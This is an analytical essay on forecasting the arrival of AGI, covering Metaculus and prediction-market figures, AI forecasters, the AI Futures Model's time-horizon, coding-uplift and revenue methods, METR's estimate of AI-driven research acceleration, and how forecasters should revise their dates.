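The Atari game is the obvious obstacle to the weaker milestone. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered the other three conditions met by February 2026. But he credited them to three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet them all. His Turing test result may not count either, because Metaculus' administrators read the Loebner condition as a test with well-informed, adversarial judges. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet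 against it because of the game and the requirement that the system be "unified". AI companies also have little commercial reason to test their best model on a 1980s video game under these exact rules, so the forecast date depends partly on when someone chooses to run the test.

The model car requirement is probably the main thing delaying Metaculus's forecast date for general AI. Because one system must meet every condition, the chance of success by a given year can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest condition. If robots have a 50% chance of being able to build the car by 2030, the chance of meeting all the conditions by then is at most 50%, however good the software is. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the question too strict for this reason, but also too lax, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects on its own or have new scientific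 ideas, and might then be useless for most remote jobs. The first flaw makes the date later, and the second makes it earlier. The second matters less than it did, now that AI has proved major mathematical conjectures and can work alone for hours. For AGI in the purely cognitive sense, the Metaculus date is therefore more likely to be too late than too early.

### How the dates have moved

In 2020 the median forecast put general AI about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The median for the weaker milestone fell just as sharply. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in early 2023 that it had dropped to January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast. The question had not resolved by the end of that month.

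The more recent medians come from two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from Longterm Wiki's copy for March 2026. The last column gives the range between the 25% and 75% dates.

| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI | Middle half, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
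| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 15, 2026 | no figure | September 2032 | no figure |
| Between mid-May and late July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Metaculus page that lists the medians in the last row is undated, but it shows the result of a question about Italian gas storage on May 15, 2026, so it must be later than that. The figures predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September and the mathematical proofs of the autumn, so they don't show the community's view in December.

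The forecast dates for both milestones moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, but the date for general AI moved much more. In the ten months or so to the end of October 2025, the weaker milestone slipped by ten months, so it stayed about two years away. The passage of time alone could explain that. General AI slipped by more than three years over a similar period, so forecasters must have changed their minds. By the summer of 2026, the date for general AI had moved two years and seven months earlier, and the date for the weaker milestone only six weeks earlier.

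Most of the change in the forecast for general AI came from the late end of the range. The date by which the community gave it a 25% chance became less than seven months earlier, while the 75% date became almost nine years earlier. People who already expected general AI soon didn't need to change their forecasts much, whereas forecasts for the 2040s largely lost their influence on the median. The resulting forecast is two decades earlier than the year LEAP panel experts gave that spring for a different definition of AGI.

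Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The model car requirement may help explain this order too. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, forecasts that put superintelligence before general AI are a good reason not to treat these dates as accurate to the nearest year.

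### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (Lance!, 2026) describes a contract on Kalshi, an American exchange, that pays $1 if a given company has the best AI at the end of 2026. A price of 68 cents implies a chance of about 68%. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 12 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side wants to trade any more.

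By mid-August traders had put more than $8.7 million into that market, in which Claude was the favourite at 66%. The question suits betting well because it ends within months and a public leaderboard, LM Arena, decides the winner. Markets on AGI have no such leaderboard to settle them, and no date by which traders can be sure of being paid.

**Thin trading.** When few people trade, the gap between the buying and selling prices is wide. In November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a Yes contract for a valuation of $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion cost 11.1 cents and a No contract cost 96.8 cents. Buying No at 96.8 cents is the same bet as selling Yes at 3.2 cents, so the prices showed only that the chance was between about 3% and 11%. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 7%.

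**Bets on AGI can tie up money for years.** Suppose a trader gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2036 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over nine years, $1 would grow to $1.42. A Yes contract would pay 60 cents on average at the end of that period, so it is worth 60 ÷ 1.42, or 42 cents, today. A No contract is worth 40 ÷ 1.42, or 28 cents, so it is a good buy only when Yes costs more than 72 cents. If Yes costs between 42 and 72 cents, this trader should not trade, and their forecast doesn't affect the price. The gap narrows if AGI could trigger an early payout or if the exchange pays interest on stakes. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that ranking forecasters by profit similarly discourages them from taking on long-term questions.

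Another problem is that someone who expects AGI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, has little reason to want winnings that are paid out when it arrives.

**Disputed criteria.** Manifold, where people bet play money, hosts markets that depend on what companies say. In Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, traders in early 2026 gave a 12% chance that OpenAI would officially announce AGI before 2027. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI a very poorly defined term days earlier. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether Brockman's remark counts as an official announcement. The remark wouldn't resolve the Metaculus question on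 general AI, because he didn't say that Astra could build the car or pass the other tests.

Prices for AGI show all three problems. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket traders gave AGI a 9% chance by 2027. A month after the Kalshi price, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which implies about a 30% chance that at least one developer will achieve it by 2030. One company can't be more likely to succeed than all of them combined, so the Kalshi traders were almost certainly betting on an easier test.

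In spring 2026, Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50%, with ten traders and a total volume of 291 mana. A price based on so little trading reflects little more than the opinions of a few people. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI had 23 traders and an expected date in early 2036. Manifold showed almost the same date in April 2025, while the Metaculus median swung by years. Part of the gap between the two sites arises because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull well beyond the median.

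Traders on Manifold have bet on whether the general question's criteria for AGI are too easy to meet. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that they are, but only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will resolve it by personal judgement.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions in 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that as recently as May, AI was only approaching the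 Metaculus Community Prediction and remained far behind the site's professional forecasters.

Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster's newsletter, attributes AI's forecasting success mainly to effort. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the newsletter's author a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The author also compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, since they were not strict head-to-head contests. This caution is more credible because the author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has a stake in the technology.

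None of this shows how well AI predicts events decades away. Even the best human forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but it amounts to only about eight months. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gave AGI even odds by 2041 on average, with individual answers ranging from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety (2023) warned that its record came mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months.

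Astral Codex Ten, which drew on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026, describes AI progress as an anomaly on which the usual forecasting methods fail. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little, which may work poorly for a technology that keeps breaking with its past. Some experts instead attribute the forecasting errors to one large, correlated run of bad luck. Both explanations fit the record so far. If the method is at fault, today's AGI forecasts are probably still too late, but if it was bad luck, they may need no correction.

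Simple fixes don't seem to work. The researchers said that an AI told to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress raises all its AI-related estimates without accounting for the consequences. AI also does poorly on conditional questions, such as how likely AGI is if governments restrict chips. The institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and it is now building a new test.

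A better test of long-range skill would be to train an AI only on old data and have it predict events that have since happened. Companies already do this over short periods by giving their systems snapshots of past information and rerunning old questions. Doing it over decades is much harder because developers have to remove everything a modern model has learned about the intervening years.

People are asking AI for long-range forecasts. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes a December 2026 demonstration of Autocast, a Metaculus tool that produces a forecast for almost any question. One of the first questions was whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

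## Calculating a date from trends in AI capability

People who forecast from a measured trend have to write down their assumptions, so a sceptic can change one number and see how far the date moves. Surveys and markets produce a date without showing how each participant reached it.

The forecaster chooses a measure of AI capability, works out how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as AGI, and extends the trend to that level. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the wait is D × log₂(target ÷ current level), where D is the doubling time. For example, a measure that doubles every six months would take three doublings, or 18 months, to rise from 10 to 80. Choosing the target is much harder than the arithmetic, because nobody knows what AGI would score.

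### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a detailed public model of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each put their own estimates into the same equations and publish separate forecasts. They date a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
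- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on these systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence.**

An Automated Coder could still be poor at law or medicine, so it isn't AGI. TED-AI, which the project's charts label AGI, is a stricter standard than matching people at cognitive work, because few people are top experts in even one field. AGI in the looser sense should therefore arrive no later than TED-AI.

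The model tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm achieves the same capability with half the computation, effective compute doubles. The model simulates how this quantity grows as companies add chips and researchers and as AI takes over some of the research. Time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue provide three ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. All the resulting dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

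### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure because most benchmarks can't track long trends. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks and timed human experts on them. The easiest were fragments of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. Human working time thus puts the weak models of 2019 and much later ones on the same scale.

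METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR then revised its tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* described growth on the new version as tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand one type of training (reinforcement learning) much faster than their total computing power.

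In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland used 4.5. They have differed far more on the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo estimated three years, then cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's figure in the model's first version was 125 years.

The table shows how this affects the date, starting from the 70 minutes that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra at 80% success and counting from the model's release in September 2026. A working year is assumed to be 2,000 hours. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure).

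| Target horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Doublings get 10% faster each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | April 2030 | December 2028 |
| 125 years | August 2032 | July 2029 |

The choice of target moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only seven months if each doubling is shorter than the last, because the horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. Whether doublings speed up therefore matters at least as much as the target, and forecasters disagree sharply about it.

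Kokotajlo uses a toy model to argue that the trend will accelerate. In the model, the quality of a piece of work rises with the time spent on it. AI starts ahead because it works faster, but people gain more from each extra hour, so they overtake AI on long enough tasks. The AI's horizon is the task length at which this happens. Once AI gains as much from an extra hour as people do, people never overtake it, and its horizon is infinite. A trend that reaches infinity at some date must grow faster than any exponential.

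A physicist commenting on the first version of the AI Futures Project's model objected that every computer is finite, so an AI's horizon must be finite too. The physicist also thought that an AI could be superhuman at coding without an infinite horizon, since a human career contains perhaps ten years of actual software work, and that a horizon of one month at 80% success might already be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that a steady exponential with a lower target was reasonable and pointed out that users can enter it in the model. Both sides can therefore accept a fairly early date while disagreeing about the shape of the curve.

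Some evidence suggests that progress is accelerating, though it comes from tasks that suit AI especially well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes software projects that would take people months or years but whose results are easy to check. An AI can write tests and keep improving its program until the program passes. Because the AI can find and fix its own mistakes, a longer project is not much harder than a shorter one. Greenblatt thinks that growth on such tasks is already faster than exponential.

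The same post gives the best reason to distrust any single horizon figure, which is that the horizon varies widely with the type of task. Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon on these easily checked tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while on randomly chosen work inside AI companies it was only a half to a third as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, and a factor of two or three equals four to six months. METR's figure may therefore be too low for easily checked tasks and too high for typical work at AI companies.

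Another reader objected that METR tested models with only basic tools, so the horizons were too short. The project replied that METR had since compared its set-up with better ones, such as Claude Code, and become more confident in its results. But the project accepted that a slightly lower target would be reasonable. Greenblatt likewise thinks better tools would help on METR's tasks but would not explain most of the gap.

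The measurements are also noisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper bound above 20 hours, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study gave little information about AGI. This still seems right for anyone who uses the trend alone, because getting a date from it requires guessing which horizon is long enough.

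### Coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a newer method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The target uplift is easier to guess than a target time horizon. Their simple calculation uses 20x and their full model implies 32x, which are less than one doubling apart, while horizons of one year and 125 years are seven doublings apart.

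The calculation extrapolates uplift minus one, the extra output that AI makes possible. Engineers without AI work at 1x, so their extra output is zero. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling of the extra output every five months, and a target of 20x. The extra output therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

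The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Target of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Halving the current extra output, from 2x to 1.5x, lengthens the wait by exactly one doubling time, so moderate errors in the starting point have little effect. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. The wait would also be much longer if AI currently helps very little, as the row for 1.04x shows.

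Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR suspected these results were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for all AI research labour, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the low and high figures.

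The doubling time relies more heavily on what employees report. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Extra output thus grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, which implies a doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

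Critics doubt the surveys themselves. A commenter in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dismisses an earlier set of Anthropic figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work, as METR had found in an experiment. The project responds that a constant bias doesn't affect the growth rate. If employees always report twice the true extra output, the doubling time is still correct. Only the starting point is wrong, and correcting it makes the predicted date five months later.

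That answer is correct but incomplete, because the two surveys were hardly comparable. The 1.25x was the median for a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the 4x was a geometric mean for a later model, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change of method. The bias may also grow as AI improves, since engineers start using it for work that nobody would have bothered to do before and count all of it as a gain.

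Newer survey results make the problem worse. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026 users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. If the starting point is 12x and Kokotajlo's other inputs stay the same, the Automated Coder would arrive in four months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought in informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount. A forecaster who uses this method should take the level of uplift from controlled studies where possible and use the surveys as a rough guide to whether it is rising or falling.

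The full model lets the doubling time vary. As AI becomes able to do nearly all coding tasks, the few that still need a person slow the work less and less, and uplift rises faster. AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo's final median in August, which combined this model with the other two methods, was November 2027, six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

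### Company revenue

The third method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year. The authors guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then extend this relationship to that level of revenue.

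Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and customers who renew an expensive subscription presumably find the product useful. But the revenue target is little more than a guess. Raising it tenfold delays the predicted date by a year if revenue keeps growing tenfold annually, and by 15 months if it grows sixfold. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. A consumer boycott would push this estimate later even if the models kept improving on schedule.

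The recent revenue growth probably can't last. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. Once Anthropic has most of the market, it can't keep growing by taking customers from OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues allow for some slowdown by using a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

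### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This struck him and made him slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the answers first.

The agreement is still weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be. One person chose all the inputs, and someone who already expects automated coding in about 2028 may find inputs that produce that date more plausible. The authors concede that they may have been unknowingly biased in this way, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs for that method. All three methods also share the model's assumptions about how effective compute will grow, and two draw heavily on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unrepresentative, both will be wrong in the same direction.

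### Corrections for unknown errors

The authors don't simply publish what the model produces. Each adjusts it for considerations that the equations leave out. These were their adjusted forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
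| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier and narrowed the range a little. Lifland moved his date later, mainly because the model probably contains mistakes that nobody has found. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat harder milestone. He said 2030, and still thinks that was the better forecast. His correction was smaller this time because the new model has had more testing. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could cause delays, whereas the model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

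Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. These figures seemed too confident to Halstead, who lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's unreliable judgement and behaviour might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit overall progress.

These adjustments are worth making because a model of this sort leaves out most of what can go wrong in a real company, and each omission tends to make the date too early. But no formula produces them, so much of the precision in the published dates comes from personal judgement. Three people with the same model and the same news ended up with medians 26 months apart, and the years by which they are 90% sure differ by four decades.

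### From automated coding to AGI

Coding is only part of AI research. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. Making the coding 20 times faster cuts the project to 52.5% of its original length, so the research goes only 1.9 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from running experiments faster or choosing better ones.

AI researchers call the ability to choose good experiments "research taste". The model's dates for everything after the Automated Coder depend heavily on how fast AI acquires it. In spring 2026 Greenblatt found that AI agents had poor taste and judgement in many areas, and that these were improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. At the rate of progress then, AI seemed at least several years away from using expensive experiments as well as the best human researchers. He put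 the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

By August, Halstead could cite preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The results are encouraging for people who expect fast progress. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, on which AI does best, so the results don't contradict Greenblatt's observation about work that is hard to check.

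A commenter on the first version of the model argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that what they learn goes out of date as models grow. The commenter guessed that almost none of it would still apply after roughly a thousandfold increase in scale. If so, automated researchers would have to keep running large experiments just to maintain their judgement, and the supply of chips would limit how fast they improved, however many copies a company ran. The project replied that adding this to the model probably wouldn't change the results much, but gave no calculation. The criticism deserves a fuller answer, since the commenter suspects that the model would produce no explosion without rapid gains in taste.

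Forecasters who roughly agree about coding can also disagree about this stage. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster expected the Automated Coder slightly sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. The model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI before a software improvement has any effect, which slows its later stages. But it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, which Lifland and Halstead both add by hand.

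The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, studying its internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Measured by Anthropic's version of the ECI, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

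Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because the figure for progress already includes the time spent waiting for experiments. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. Two of the three authors had moved their August forecasts later to allow for unknown errors, but the first big error to emerge implied earlier dates.

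The November post uses several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone between the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
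| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the authors run the model many times with different inputs, discard every run that doesn't match METR's estimate, and take the median date from the rest. If they also require the runs to show a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the date moves later, because the remaining runs accelerate less steeply. All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

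These forecasts depend heavily on one company and one index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3 times, at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae adds that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

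METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would become a serious obstacle in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in its final view. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

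Sarma and colleagues argue that influential models of AI progress should be independently stress-tested, as climate and economic models are. Outsiders can enter their own numbers into the AI Futures Model on its website, but they can't check the evidence behind its most important new input, because before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

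## Revising a date

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Model, had pushed back his forecast of AI doom. By November, he and his co-authors thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. A forecaster who changes dates this often may be following the evidence closely or may have no stable view. Readers need the probabilities behind the dates to tell which, because a median date can move without any news about AI.

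### When a date should move

Suppose a forecaster today gives the chances in the second column below, which put the median date at the end of 2032. The other columns show what the same person should believe at the end of 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived, first with no other news and then with evidence of faster progress. All the figures are invented.

| AGI by the end of | Forecast today | No AGI by the end of 2028 | No AGI, but faster progress |
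|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 25% | 12% | 18% |
| 2030 | 35% | 24% | 35% |
| 2031 | 43% | 33% | 50% |
| 2032 | 50% | 41% | 56% |
| 2033 | 56% | 48% | 61% |
| 2034 | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| 2035 | 65% | 59% | 69% |

The third column drops the 15 points for dates that have passed and rescales the other 85 so that they total 100. The median now falls in early 2034, so the passage of time alone has delayed it by about 16 months.

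For the last column, suppose that progress speeds up sharply during 2028, and that this is twice as likely if AGI is coming between 2029 and 2031 as if it is coming later or never. The 28 points for those three years double to 56, and the other 57 stay the same. The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is then 56 out of 113, or about 50%, and the median is a year earlier than the original. If the speed-up were only about 1.5 times as likely with AGI coming in those three years, it would just cancel the effect of waiting.

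Forecasters can also revise a date because progress didn't speed up. In 2025, Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that progress would be unusually fast that year. It wasn't, so he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be automated early. He saw a reasonable case for raising it instead, because METR's time-horizon trend had held up and extrapolating it to 2033 looked safer. But he thought the lack of a speed-up mattered more.

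The same result can also justify a large revision for one forecaster and almost none for another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people may expect AGI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores reveal little about real work. A surprisingly high score counts against the first belief but barely affects the second. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, and Mechanize, a company co-founded by the researcher Ege Erdil.

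### Revisions that a forecaster could have foreseen

A forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. In the example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 starts at 50%. There is a 15% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, which would raise the figure to 100%, and an 85% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 41.2%. The average is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 41.2, or 50%. If the average were 60%, the forecaster would already have reason to believe 60% and should give that figure now.

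This is why a string of revisions in one direction can reveal an error. Imagine someone who cuts the chance of AGI by 2032 by ten points a year because each new model disappoints them, when the passing of time without AGI justifies a much smaller cut. After the second or third cut, they can predict the next one. They are expecting too much of new models and should correct for that all at once. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks prominent forecasters, states the same rule, but its author admits to having a fair idea which way their own forecast will move next.

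The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median. The forecaster in the table can be 85% sure that waiting will push the median later without making a mistake, because there is a 15% chance that AGI arrives during the wait. The size of the revisions also matters. Someone who each month has a 90% chance of lowering a probability by one point and a 10% chance of raising it by nine expects no change on average, but has a 39% chance of making nine cuts in a row. A run of small revisions in one direction is therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake than a run of large ones.

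Forecasters can also revise too much. If a probability starts at p and the question eventually resolves, the squares of all the revisions should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that total is 0.25, which is enough for 25 revisions of 10 points but only about six of 20 points. Someone who moves by 20 points after every big model release is probably overreacting.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

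AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median dates for AGI, by which they mean the model's TED-AI milestone. The April 2026 figures are approximate because they are based on the project's spring update, in which both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
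| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Both had already moved their dates much earlier, Kokotajlo from about 2070 in 2018 and Lifland from 2060 in 2021. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought the AI safety field attracted people who expected AGI soon. He moved to 2050 in 2022, after AI did far better than he had expected on two benchmarks. He has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with earlier dates. That is a poor reason unless those people had evidence he lacked, and it is the same bias he had tried to correct for in 2021.

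Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 shortly before the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He credited an argument, which Lifland had helped develop, about how far AI would still be from automating coding once it had mastered the benchmarks. But he suspected that he found the argument convincing because gains from pretraining, the first stage of training a model, had recently slowed.

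Both men moved their dates later during the rest of 2025. Lifland corrected errors in the group's old model and accounted for evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. He then moved his date again because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo changed his date after a conversation with Greenblatt, and said in November that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. His median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026. The passage of time alone can't explain a shift that large, so he had changed his mind.

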